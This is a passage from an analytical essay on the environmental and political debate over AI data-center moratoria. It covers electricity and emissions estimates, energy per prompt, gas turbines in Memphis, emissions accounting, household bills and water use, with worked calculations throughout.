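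For Macdonald, the environmental costs could justify a moratorium only if they met at least one of these conditions:

- They are rivalrous, meaning that they noticeably worsen climate change or shortages for everyone else.
- No narrower policy could deal with them.
- They will last.

He illustrates rivalry with a student who finds a doughnut missing, which is a greater loss from a box of three than from a box of twenty. By his account, data centers and cryptocurrencies together use about 2% of the world's energy, so their use is like the loss from the larger box. The 2% is closer to their share of electricity, and his figure for water is far too low, but the corrected figures would still be small shares of the world total. Cattle farming causes 41% of deforestation, so anyone who would ban data centers on these grounds should also restrict beef.

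This reasoning applies better to a shortage than to the climate. As Masley points out, the climate responds only to the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air, so a tonne does the same damage whether a large industry or a small one emits it. Two hundred industries that each caused 0.5% of emissions would together account for all emissions, yet each could argue that its share was small.

A share of the world total also doesn't show what happens in particular places. Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* describes a complex planned in Utah that would use twice as much electricity as the whole state does now. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI put its data center in a former appliance factory by Boxtown. Cardoso Llach writes in *The Mississippi Colossus* that the neighborhood was dealing with air pollution and resisting it long before AI. According to *The earthly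 limits of data centre resistance*, host communities report higher utility bills, noise, pollution, and few of the promised jobs. The neighbors get most of the nuisance from computing that people all over the world use. This is the ecological critics' strongest reply to the argument from proportion, and Masley partly concedes it with his own test about what neighbors notice.

Macdonald illustrates narrower remedies with a town and a data center that draw water from the same lake. If the data center's demand pushes up the price of water, the government could reserve most of the lake for the town, or tax pollution and heavy water use, without closing the data center. These are sensible policies, but they protect nobody until a government adopts them. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, proposes a halt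 that would end once public protections were in place, and so treats a moratorium as a way to get the narrower remedies.

Macdonald expects the costs to fade as AI becomes more efficient and demand levels off, and he points out that earlier generations put up with cars and coal smoke for much longer. But the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime will stay in the air long after data centers become efficient. And people's tolerance of coal smoke is weak evidence that they were right to put up with it, since many of them had no vote.

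Requiring only one of the three conditions is also a problem, because a trivial harm that lasted forever, such as an ugly view, would meet the last condition and so could justify a ban. A better test would require both serious harm and the lack of any remedy a government is likely to adopt. That test might justify a ban in a particular town but not worldwide.

### Clean power and who gets it

One response to the objection that data centers use dirty electricity is to clean up the grid. Masley argues that the goal should be a grid that runs entirely on green power, and that eliminating computing's 1.5% share of electricity use would not make the rest of the grid any cleaner.

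AI companies could help pay for the shift to low-carbon power. A wind farm or a reactor costs a great deal before it earns anything, and banks lend more readily to a developer whose customer has promised to buy the power for years at an agreed price. Technology companies can make such promises even for unproven technologies. *The world needs more data centers, not fewer*, an enthusiastic post on the blog of the law firm Holland & Hart, cites Microsoft's contract for fusion power from Helion Energy and Google's geothermal plants.

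Data center owners can afford to pay more for clean power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimates that opening a year late would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. Its owner should therefore be willing to pay at least double the usual price of electricity to open a year sooner. A center of that size running constantly would use 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. Spread over ten years, a $500 million loss is about $57 per megawatt-hour, which would cover a large premium for clean power.

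Unfortunately, the same estimate explains why a company might not choose clean power. The company will take whichever source it can get soonest. Tech Policy Press' *To change data centers, flip the narrative on sustainability* reports the industry's priorities as "speed, speed, speed, cost, and only then sustainability". Buyers of large gas turbines now wait five years or more, so solar panels and batteries will sometimes be faster, but any benefit to the climate is incidental.

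The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation and productivity growth, wants to change the rules of the electricity system instead. Its report *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (Omaar and Pasricha, 2026) argues that electricity use is a problem only if it causes a specific harm. It adds that data centers will account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand between 2024 and 2030.

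Omaar and Pasricha treat household bills in the same way. In some regions, utilities pay generators to reserve capacity for forecast demand, so residents can pay for data centers that nobody has built yet. In regions where generators earn money only for the power they deliver, similar growth does not cause the same jump in prices. Omaar and Pasricha would also encourage data centers to move work to hours when the grid is less busy. Salo (2026) reports in *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* that the governors of Montana, Wyoming and Missouri joined a voluntary pledge, brokered by the White House, under which developers cover their fair share of energy, water and grid costs. The pledge might protect households, but it does not make the power clean.

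Critics also doubt that a data center that runs on clean power is as harmless as it looks. Suppose a region uses 100 units of electricity, 40 of them clean and 60 from fossil fuels. A new data center needs 10 units and pays for a solar farm that produces 10. Fossil generation stays at 60, and the company can truthfully call its supply clean. But if the region had built the solar farm without the data center, fossil generation would have fallen to 50. The sustainability news site Trellis ran a piece on this worry with a blunter headline, *AI data centers are undermining climate solutions*.

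The strength of this argument depends on what is limiting clean power in the region. If solar developers lack customers, the company's money pays for a solar farm that nobody would otherwise have built, and the climate is no worse off. If they lack grid connections or suitable land, the data center uses clean power that could have replaced a gas plant. A government could require data centers to add clean power beyond what the region already planned to build. Companies in a hurry are unlikely to do this voluntarily, and Lohmann would still object to the land they used.

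### The dispute in *Jacobin*

Some socialists share the critics' anger about concentrated wealth but reject their remedy. Holly Buck, who teaches environment and sustainability at the University at Buffalo, started the argument in April with *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), an article in Jacobin, a leading American socialist magazine. She called a data center moratorium "a terrible idea" and a strategic blunder for the Left that would probably concentrate wealth further. She was responding to a national bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and to proposals in at least twelve states. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

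Buck sees these campaigns as a form of "not in my backyard" politics, in which residents use local rules to keep out development. The host of *DSA v Data Centers*, a Democratic Socialists of America podcast episode, understood offshoring to be one of Buck's main objections. On this argument, if Americans refuse data centers, companies will build them in other countries, which an internationalist should not want.

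Her point about wealth is also plausible, because a halt to construction, like a cap, would make existing data centers more valuable. Depp (2026), who writes from the opposite end of politics, likewise argues in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* that a moratorium rations computing without adding any. Such rationing would favor rich customers.

Buck wants public control. Her earlier article, Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025), proposed regulating AI companies much as governments regulate electricity suppliers, with public jobs for workers who lose theirs. Others would nationalize the companies. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public should own AI because humanity's collective work built it, and that any bailout after a crash should give the public ownership. Sanders has since announced a plan to put half of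 the largest AI companies into public hands. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could stay in control even after nationalization. Further to the left, the World Socialist Web Site (2026) rejects moratoria altogether, arguing that they "would not restore a single lost job" and would freeze a tool that could help to liberate people.

Aaron Regunberg replied to Buck within weeks in *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (Jacobin, 2026). He sees a moratorium as the only leverage people have to win democratic control, not as the goal itself, because companies have much less reason to bargain once they have finished building than while they still need permission. He also sees a potential coalition in places such as Howell Township, Michigan, where conservative farmers fought a data center. *It's Time to Topple the AI Oligarchy* (Kampf-Lassin, 2026)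 treats the campaign to halt construction as part of a wider effort to run AI for the public.

Regunberg has the stronger argument about timing. No American government is about to take over the large AI companies, but dozens of cities, towns and counties have already enacted moratoria. If public ownership is decades away, the real alternative to a moratorium is more private expansion. But the leverage a moratorium provides is useful only if someone uses it. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) points out that a pause works only if officials use the time to collect and publish data and to work with companies and residents. If New York's year-long pause ends without new rules, Buck will look closer to being right.

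Dutch opposition to a Meta data center is relevant to her worry about offshoring. Meta won council approval for the huge facility in Zeewolde in December 2021, according to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). The Dutch government then imposed a moratorium on the largest data centers, an anti-data-center party won control of the council, and the Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. Meta gave up in July 2022. Resistance in many countries makes offshoring harder, but internationalists should still worry that companies may end up building wherever people have the least power to refuse.

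Construction workers are a harder problem for socialists who support moratoria. The podcast's host said that building data centers in eastern Oregon had been the steadiest work her brother ever had. Her guest, a nurses' union representative who campaigns for a moratorium in Portland, thought it would be ridiculous to tell union builders to turn such work down. He asked instead why these were the good jobs on offer when the city's roads were in terrible condition. Public works could employ the same people, but a moratorium would stop the data center jobs at once without funding any road work.

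Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, take a position between Buck's and Regunberg's. They welcome the local campaigns as a starting point but worry that focusing on buildings distracts people from the political and financial power of AI companies.

### Growth, medicine and China

The think tanks that attacked New York's order care less about who owns AI than about how much of it gets built. In a statement the day the news broke, ITIF (2026) accepted that communities deserve clear standards on energy, water and noise, but wanted the government to write them faster rather than freeze investment in infrastructure that it said someone would build anyway. In *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America*, the R Street Institute, which favors free markets and limited government, predicted fewer jobs, lower tax revenue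 and perhaps "forgone life-saving innovations". Allison Schrager, an economist at the conservative Manhattan Institute, calls such restrictions "friction" in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth*. She argues that friction always reduces growth somewhat, though she allows that a few restrictions may be prudent.

R Street cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis finding that AI-related investment added more to American growth in 2025 than information technology did during the dot-com boom. It also offers Europe as a warning, blaming heavy regulation for the continent's dependence on foreign technology.

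These critics' arguments against New York's moratorium cannot all be true at once. Schrager says that if one state does not build data centers, another will. If so, New York loses jobs and taxes, but the country loses very little and China gains nothing. The national argument applies only to a national moratorium, or to so many state moratoriums that companies run out of places to build. Bloomberg's editorial *Data Centers Aren’t the Enemy — They’re the Future* (2026) addresses the right policy when it calls a nationwide halt a "historic mistake".

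Lost GDP alone will not persuade a degrowth economist, who can also ask who bears the loss. Carnegie's $500 million is a loss to the owner of a data center, not to the town beside it. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* argues that host communities give large tax breaks and get few permanent jobs in return. It also argues that the industry is building for undemonstrated demand, citing an estimate that the industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to make the construction profitable. Depp concedes that some communities have struck bad bargains. He also remarks that Americans want to win the AI race but want the data centers built in someone else's town, which is partly an argument for paying host communities more.

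The possible harm to medical research is a more serious objection, since degrowth writers value health as much as anyone. A moratorium on construction would not switch off the roughly 4,000 data centers that Bloomberg counts in the United States, and only some of the computing in new ones would go to medical research. But if computing became scarce and companies sold it to the highest bidder, a university laboratory might be among the first to go without. Unlike a plain moratorium, Li's plan to reserve computing for uses such as public health would avoid this.

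Senator John Fetterman's entire response to New York's order was "China wins". Senator Chuck Schumer had warned in January 2025 that if the United States fell behind on AI, it would fall behind in everything else, including its military. Kwet would answer that American dominance of technology is much of the problem, and that it harms people in poorer countries. That will not persuade anyone who thinks Chinese dominance would be worse, and a moratorium in one country gives them no reason to think China would stop too.

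## How much electricity AI uses and what it emits

Supporters of expansion argue that data centers use a small share of the world's electricity, and Kwet agrees, despite sharing almost none of their politics. But Kwet used figures from 2020 and Masley used figures from 2024, and data centers' electricity use has grown quickly since then.

### Data centers' share of world electricity

The most widely used estimates come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than the year before. One terawatt-hour would supply about 93,000 American homes for a year. Data centers' share of global electricity use in 2025 was about 1.7%, based on the total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity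 demand growth set to accelerate*.

In November 2026, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected that data centers would use roughly 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the agency forecasts world electricity use of 33,600 TWh that year, which would make data centers' share about 3%.

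The implied growth rate is

(1,000 / 485)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.156

or about 15.6% a year, more than four times the rate the agency expects for electricity as a whole. At that rate data centers' use doubles in less than five years. If it continued for another decade, they would use more than 4,000 TWh in 2040. The IEA does not predict this, but it shows why a small share today is only a partial answer to critics who object to the growth.

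### What is measured and what is modeled

Nobody meters all the world's data centers, so the IEA models their electricity consumption from server shipments (*Key questions on energy and AI*, 2026). Company reports cover only part of the total. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used about 110 TWh in 2024, roughly a quarter of the IEA's estimate for all data centers that year, and the agency had to estimate Amazon's share from water figures. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) cites an estimate by the research company Gartner of 447 TWh for all data centers in 2025, which is 8% below the IEA's figure.

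AI's share of the total is less certain. The IEA counts "AI-focused" data centers separately, meaning those with large numbers of the specialized chips that train and run models. It expects them to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. They therefore used at most about 155 TWh in 2025, which is a little under a third of the 485 TWh used by all data centers and about 0.5% of the world's electricity. Gartner counts servers instead of buildings and gets a similar result, with AI servers using 31% of data centers' electricity in 2026. Most of the rest goes to older services such as email, streaming and banking. A critic who attributes all 485 TWh to AI overstates its use about threefold, although consumption at AI-focused centers grew by 50% in 2025.

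Estimates of how AI's electricity use divides between training and inference are mostly guesswork. The IEA writes that the balance has "shifted decisively" to inference but gives no percentages. No company that has published how much energy a query uses has said how it will divide its planned capacity between training, chat, video and agents.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2024 the IEA's *Electricity 2024* warned that data centers, including cryptocurrency mining, could use more than 1,000 TWh by 2026. Gartner now expects data centers to use about 565 TWh in 2026, and adding cryptocurrency mining would not close the gap. The IEA's next forecast, in April 2025, was much lower, at 945 TWh by 2030. Consumption in 2025 grew about as fast as the IEA had projected. The agency raised its 2030 forecast to about 950 TWh in April 2026 and to roughly 1,000 TWh in November, though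 some of the latest change may come from rounding or a different scenario.

One year of accurate predictions is only weak evidence that a five-year forecast is right. Gartner expects electricity use to exceed 1,200 TWh in 2030, which would require growth of about 22% a year. The IEA thinks shortages of memory chips, turbines and grid connections make such rapid growth less likely before 2030, but that growth could more plausibly exceed expectations after that.

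Lists of planned projects are a poor guide to future electricity demand. In Texas, requests to connect large users, mainly data centers, rose from 63 gigawatts (GW) in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 GW. The IEA expects developers to build only a limited and uncertain share of these projects. Adding up announcements therefore overstates likely growth, whether critics do it to show the threat or companies do it to show the opportunity.

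### Ireland, Virginia and other clusters

Data centers cluster near customers, fiber-optic cables and one another. The IEA finds that they use as much as 20–30% of the electricity in some states and metropolitan areas with clusters. Ireland's Central Statistics Office put their share of the country's metered electricity at 22% in 2024, and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated about 26% for Virginia in 2023. Grid operators in both places have to plan around this one industry, though that isn't true worldwide.

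Proposed data centers can need more power than a smaller grid can supply. After the Canadian province of Alberta set out to attract data centers, developers asked for 16 GW of connections, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 GW. According to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), the IEA calculates that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together draw 50 GW, about equal to Britain's peak demand.

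### Energy per prompt

The best published measurement of a chatbot's electricity use comes from Google, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recorded the power supplied to the machines that run the Gemini app and added the energy for cooling and for idle machines kept ready in case demand rises. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as nine seconds of television. When the researchers counted only the active AI chips, as several earlier studies had, the figure fell to 0.10 Wh.

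Other recent estimates are close to this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, without explaining the method. A 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh still circulates, but it is roughly ten times too high for an ordinary prompt today.

Google's figure leaves out training, the networks outside its data centers, and users' own devices. It also covers only text prompts in one app. The Decoder criticized the company for drawing attention to a single query when the environmental impact comes from billions of them.

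Another limit is that the figure is a median, so half of all prompts use more, and it does not show how much more. Suppose that 99 out of 100 requests use 0.24 Wh each and one, a long task for an agent, uses 150 Wh. The median is still 0.24 Wh, but the average is 1.74 Wh, about seven times as high. Calculating total energy use requires the average, but Google chose the median as its headline figure.

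Bahi collected 134 published estimates and, as far as possible, adjusted them to cover the same equipment. The table gives a typical value for each of several tasks.

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Equivalent in short chat answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 1 |
| One image | 1.2 | 4 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 9 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 14 |
| Very long input | 40 | 118 |
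| Short video | 124 | 365 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 441 |

The first row is the most reliable, because five independent estimates for large chat services agree within a factor of 1.8. The reasoning figure comes almost entirely from one modeling study, and individual estimates range from 1.1 to 34 Wh.

The energy used to generate video varies even more. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025) tested seven open models and found that a clip took anywhere from 0.14 Wh to more than 415 Wh. Larger models, longer clips and more processing steps raised energy use. The highest figure was for Wan 2.1 14B, but *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) tested the same model, also with default settings, and its results imply only about 80 Wh. An energy figure for an AI video therefore means little unless the model, hardware and settings are also given.

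Agents use so much energy because they call a model many times and make it read the task's history again at each step. *WFDB-x* (2026) documents a software project in which a main agent and 166 helpers worked for 15 days, rewriting a package in seven programming languages. They read 4.73 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Even if the system had stored all of that text from earlier steps, which makes rereading cheaper, reading it would have taken about 184 kilowatt-hours by the paper's energy factors:

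4,730 million tokens × 39 Wh per million ≈ 184,000 Wh

This is as much electricity as 770,000 median Gemini prompts use, or as an average American home uses in six days. But a programmer's 100-watt computer would use the same amount in 230 eight-hour days, so whether the agents used more energy than people doing the same work depends on how much work they replaced. The factors are also rough, since an analyst derived them from the energy of a typical query and the prices Anthropic charges for different kinds of tokens.

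### How small prompts and large totals fit together

The IEA multiplied the cost of a prompt by a very large number of users. It assumed 10 billion queries a day, four times what ChatGPT received in mid-2025, and a generous 1 Wh for each:

10 billion × 1 Wh × 365 days ≈ 3.65 TWh a year

Ordinary chat accounts for less than 1% of the electricity data centers use, so it cannot explain the industry's demand for power. Giving up a few prompts a day to help the climate would save almost no electricity.

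Heavier uses can account for much more of AI's electricity use. Bahi calculates that a billion people each using *E* watt-hours a day draw an average of *E*/24 gigawatts. If each of them ran one coding-agent task a day, at 150 Wh per task, they would draw 6.25 GW, which adds up to 55 TWh a year. Ten tasks each would take about 550 TWh, more than all data centers used in 2025. Few people use agents this heavily yet, and the energy needed for each task is falling fast. But agents can work without anyone waiting for an answer, so human attention no longer limits how much computing a person can use.

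Google's 0.24 Wh and the IEA's 1,000 TWh are compatible because the first describes a light use of AI in 2025, while the second includes training, agents, video and all the older work of data centers. When a company defends a gigawatt data center by citing the electricity one prompt uses, it doesn't explain what the data center is for.

### Gas plants for data centers

Data centers' emissions depend mainly on the source of their electricity. The IEA expects those emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. In 2030 renewables would supply more than a third of data centers' electricity, gas about 30% and coal, mostly in China, about 20%. Renewables and gas would grow by roughly the same amount, so clean power would not meet all of the new demand.

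Data center developers in the United States are planning their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Plans worldwide exceed 100 GW, all but about 13 GW of it in the United States. Most of this capacity may never run. The IEA tracked 63 of the plants by satellite and found in February 2026 that construction had not started on three quarters of the capacity. It expects 15 to 27 GW to power data centers by 2030.

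On-site gas is also expensive, because turbines are out of service for 5–15% of the year due to failures or maintenance. A 1 GW data center would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines to have power as reliable as the grid's.

Emissions would be substantial even at the low end of the forecast. If 15 GW of turbines supplied 10 GW on average, at the 40% efficiency that the IEA assumes, they would emit about half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, or 44 million tonnes a year. This is about a quarter of what all data centers emit now, and it excludes methane that leaks from wells and pipelines. Turbines can also run for decades, so a plant built as a temporary "bridge" may keep emitting long after the data center is connected to the grid.

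### Google's emissions and two ways of counting them

Google's latest results show that buying clean power can keep a company's operational emissions from rising with its electricity use. In 2025 its electricity use rose 37% while emissions from its operations fell 2%, according to Brandt (2026) in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. Brandt, the company's chief sustainability officer, takes this as proof that Google can decouple its growth from its carbon footprint.

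The claim is true only of operations. Supply-chain emissions rose 25%, largely because suppliers in Asia made more chips and servers on grids with little clean power. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's total emissions rose 18%, the largest annual increase it has disclosed. Emissions grew more slowly than electricity use, which is relative decoupling. This satisfies neither degrowth critics nor Google's own net-zero goal. Brandt writes that the company's climate goals are "getting harder" to reach.

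The 2% fall also depends on market-based accounting, which calculates emissions from the electricity a company has contracted to buy. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies it. A data center that uses 100,000 megawatt-hours a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour has location-based emissions of 40,000 tonnes. If the owner buys the same amount of wind power in a neighboring region, the data center's market-based emissions can fall to zero, even though it still runs partly on gas at night.

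Neither method shows whether Google's purchases led anyone to build more clean power, but location-based emissions follow electricity use more closely. If the grids it uses had become 5% cleaner in 2025, a 37% rise in electricity use would have raised its location-based emissions by about 30%.

The choice of accounting method also affects the figure for a single prompt. Google's estimate of 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide is market-based. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, using 0.24 Wh would emit about 0.1 grams.

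Hourly matching would narrow the gap between the two methods by requiring clean power in the same hours a company uses electricity. Google and Microsoft have set targets to do this by 2030. The IEA finds that matching up to 80% of hours with wind, solar and batteries costs about as much as matching over a whole year. Matching the remaining hours costs more because it requires more storage or sources that run around the clock.

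### Air pollution in Memphis

Gas turbines also release pollutants that, unlike carbon dioxide, mainly harm people nearby. They heat air until its nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles.

xAI's data center near Boxtown in Memphis is the best-known case. The IEA describes a Tennessee project that started with more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, the largest data center yet to use on-site generation as its main source of power. The operator removed some of the turbines once a 150-megawatt grid connection and batteries were ready. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents, estimated in 2025 that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That July the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 of them.

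The estimate covers only what the turbines could release. Residents' exposure also depends on the wind, the height of the exhaust stacks, the pollution controls and how often the turbines ran. Boxtown's air was polluted before xAI arrived, so an illness there is hard to trace to one source. To measure their effect, researchers would need air readings from before and after the turbines started, both upwind and downwind. Still, residents faced a real risk so that xAI could start computing sooner, and a grid connection or stricter pollution controls could have avoided much of that risk.

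### Household electricity bills

Data centers can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Customers share a grid's large fixed costs, such as power lines and plants. If these costs are $1 billion a year and customers buy 10 TWh a year, each kilowatt-hour includes 10 cents of fixed costs. A data center that buys another 2 TWh lowers this to 8.3 cents if the grid has spare capacity, but raises it to 11.7 cents if the utility has to spend another $400 million a year on new plants and lines to serve it. The IEA also concludes that demand growth can lower prices where supply is plentiful and raise them where it is tight.

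American evidence fits both cases. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to fare better on electricity prices. But most of that period came before the current surge in demand, and the growth came from many kinds of customers.

The independent monitor of PJM, a grid operator that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, found the opposite effect in its region. It calculated that existing and expected data centers had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of reserving power plants for the year starting in June 2025. That is about $140 per resident, though businesses pay part of it. Many of those data centers had not been built yet, which supports Omaar and Pasricha's point about regions that pay in advance for forecast demand.

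Brandt writes that Google structures its deals to cover the full cost of the power it uses. This protects neighbors from paying for Google's electricity, but they may still face higher market prices when a large new buyer competes for a limited supply. Regulators can shift more of the cost to data centers through special rates and long contracts that require them to pay even if they use less power than they requested.

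### Waste heat as a planetary limit

As Li points out, computers turn the electricity they use into waste heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, propose treating AI's heat as a tenth planetary boundary. They calculate that the Earth can absorb another 1.42 × 10²³ joules before it reaches 1.5°C of warming. It currently gains about 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, because it receives more energy from the sun than it sends back to space. At that rate, it would reach 1.5°C in 6.5 years, which they think unchecked AI could shorten to four or five.

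Their own numbers show that AI's heat is far too small to do this. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, the 485 TWh that all data centers used in 2025 is an average of about 55 GW. The Earth's energy imbalance is about 694,000 GW, so

55 / 694,000 ≈ 0.00008

or 0.008%. By this measure, the heat from data centers shortens the 6.5-year countdown by about four and a half hours. Counting the heat that power plants release might double or triple the figure, and use is expected to double by 2030, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of 1%. To cut the countdown to five years, AI would have to release about 206,000 GW of heat, more than ten times all the energy that people now use.

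Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that AI's heat is "currently a minor factor" and that carbon emissions are the main cause of the imbalance. Their argument relies on future growth, and exponential growth eventually makes any small share large. If data centers' heat grew 15.6% a year, it would reach 1% of today's imbalance in about 33 years. But data centers would then use twice as much electricity as the whole world did in 2025, and shortages of power, chips and money would probably stop this growth much earlier. Pueyo's concern about waste heat from an enormous fusion-powered economy applies to that distant future. For the coming decades, the carbon dioxide from data centers' power plants matters far more, because it keeps trapping heat for centuries after the data centers shut down.

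## Water, minerals and electronic waste

Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water, in amounts that are small for a country but can be large for a town. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) finds that water has been a major reason for local opposition to data centers but not a major factor in where companies build them. It cites an analysis in which two thirds of the data centers built or in development since 2022 were in areas of high water stress.

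### Withdrawal, consumption and cooling

Published figures often confuse water withdrawal with water consumption. Withdrawal is all the water that a user takes from a river, an aquifer or a public supply. Consumption is the part that does not return to the source, usually because it evaporates. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that city homes consume 5–15% of the water they withdraw, since most of it goes down the drain. Data centers typically consume 70–90% of the water they withdraw.

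A data center uses water on site mainly for cooling. Off site, power plants use water to generate its electricity, and factories use water to make its equipment. Studies that Cooley and Shimabuku reviewed put off-site consumption at 2.4 to 12 times on-site consumption. But power plants mostly use water that has not been treated for drinking, whereas American data centers get an estimated 97% of their on-site water from public systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026).

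Data center cooling has two stages. Air or liquid first carries heat away from the chips. The liquid usually circulates in a closed loop, so this stage consumes almost no water. The building must then release the heat outdoors. A cooling tower evaporates water, which absorbs heat. A dry cooler instead blows outside air over pipes, which uses no water but needs more electricity, especially on hot days. A company that advertises a closed loop may therefore be describing only the first stage. One data center under construction in Indiana has a closed loop, yet its owner has secured 8 million gallons of water a day for the second stage in hot weather.

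Han and colleagues cite company disclosures that water-cooled data centers use 25–35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. The difference over a year can be much smaller. One company runs two data centers in Nevada, and the one that mostly avoids evaporation uses 6–10% more electricity for the same computing.

AI computing does not have to consume more water than other computing, because a data center's water use depends more on its design than on what its chips are computing. A modeling study that Cooley and Shimabuku cite estimated that AI data centers consume about 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, five times the American average. But Microsoft reports that its liquid-cooled AI data centers use no water for cooling, while one with cooling towers uses 750 million to 1,150 million liters a year.

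### National and company totals

American data centers used 17.4 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, three times as much as in 2014, according to estimates that Anderson and Stellato collected in *Thirst for Data*. Power plants consumed another 211 billion gallons to supply the data centers with electricity. The total was about 626 million gallons a day.

Willison, in *The AI water issue is fake*, quotes Masley's figure of 132 billion gallons a day for all American freshwater consumption. Data centers' share would then be just under 0.5%, or 0.04% for on-site use alone. Masley's own estimate is 0.2%. In a critique of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, Masley (2025) says one reason for a lower figure is that many studies count evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams but ignore the rain those reservoirs collect. All of these shares are small beside that of irrigation,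 which accounts for 43% of water withdrawals in the contiguous United States.

Companies' total water use is rising quickly. Axios reports that Google consumed 10.9 billion gallons in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Its electricity use grew almost as fast, so the water it consumed per unit of electricity barely changed. Amazon's data centers used over 9 billion liters, or about 2.4 billion gallons, according to The CSR Journal's *Amazon Says Its Data Centres Used Over 9 Billion Litres of Water*. The two totals are hard to compare because Amazon also counts water it later discharges. Amazon's total leaves out the water power plants use.

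Comparisons with crops can also mislead because the water comes from different sources. While OpenAI was training GPT-4 in Iowa, Microsoft's data centers there consumed about 11.5 million gallons of water in one month, which was 6% of the local water district's supply, according to Hao's book. Masley calculates that about 70 acres of corn would use the same amount. Both figures can be correct, but much of the corn's water is rain, which no utility has to treat or pump. Han and colleagues make the same objection to comparisons with hamburgers, since less than 2% of the water needed to produce the meat may come from public systems.

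They also object to comparisons with golf courses, because golf courses get only about 10% or less of their water from drinking supplies. But Masley's point may still hold. In Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, golf courses use 29 billion gallons a year and data centers use about 905 million. A tenth of the golf courses' water would still be about three times what the data centers use.

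### Peak demand in a small water system

Annual totals also don't show when a data center uses water. Utilities must build treatment plants, pumps and pipes for the day of highest demand. That day usually comes in a heat wave, when data centers also need the most cooling.

Han and colleagues describe a large AI data center in Wisconsin that will use about 23,000 gallons on an average day, or 8.4 million gallons a year. This is only slightly more than a large American office building, which averages 18,000 gallons a day in the survey that Cooley and Shimabuku use. But the owner has asked for up to 700,000 gallons a day, so

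700,000 / 23,000 ≈ 30

The utility would have to reserve 30 times the data center's average water demand, though cooling would need water for at most 480 hours a year. A hospital's highest daily water use is usually less than three times its average. On the hottest day, the data center could use as much water as 39 large offices use on an ordinary day.

This can be more than a small system has to spare. A developer asked for 1.2 million gallons a day in another Wisconsin town, which had about 12,000 residents and less than 2 million gallons a day of unused capacity. The request reportedly led to upgrades that cost the developer more than $100 million. In Newton County, Georgia, where a data center project requested about 6 million gallons a day, a water official said "we just don't have the water." The county projected that water rates would rise 33% over two years to pay for new industrial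 demand and other growth, unless it found outside funding.

Han and colleagues add up such requests nationally and estimate that American data centers will need 697 million to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030 if they keep using as much water per unit of computing as in 2024. New York City uses about 1,000 million gallons a day. If companies cut their water use per unit of computing by 10% a year, the range would fall to 227 million to 604 million. The new capacity would typically be worth around $10 billion, which is little to the AI industry but a lot to small utilities.

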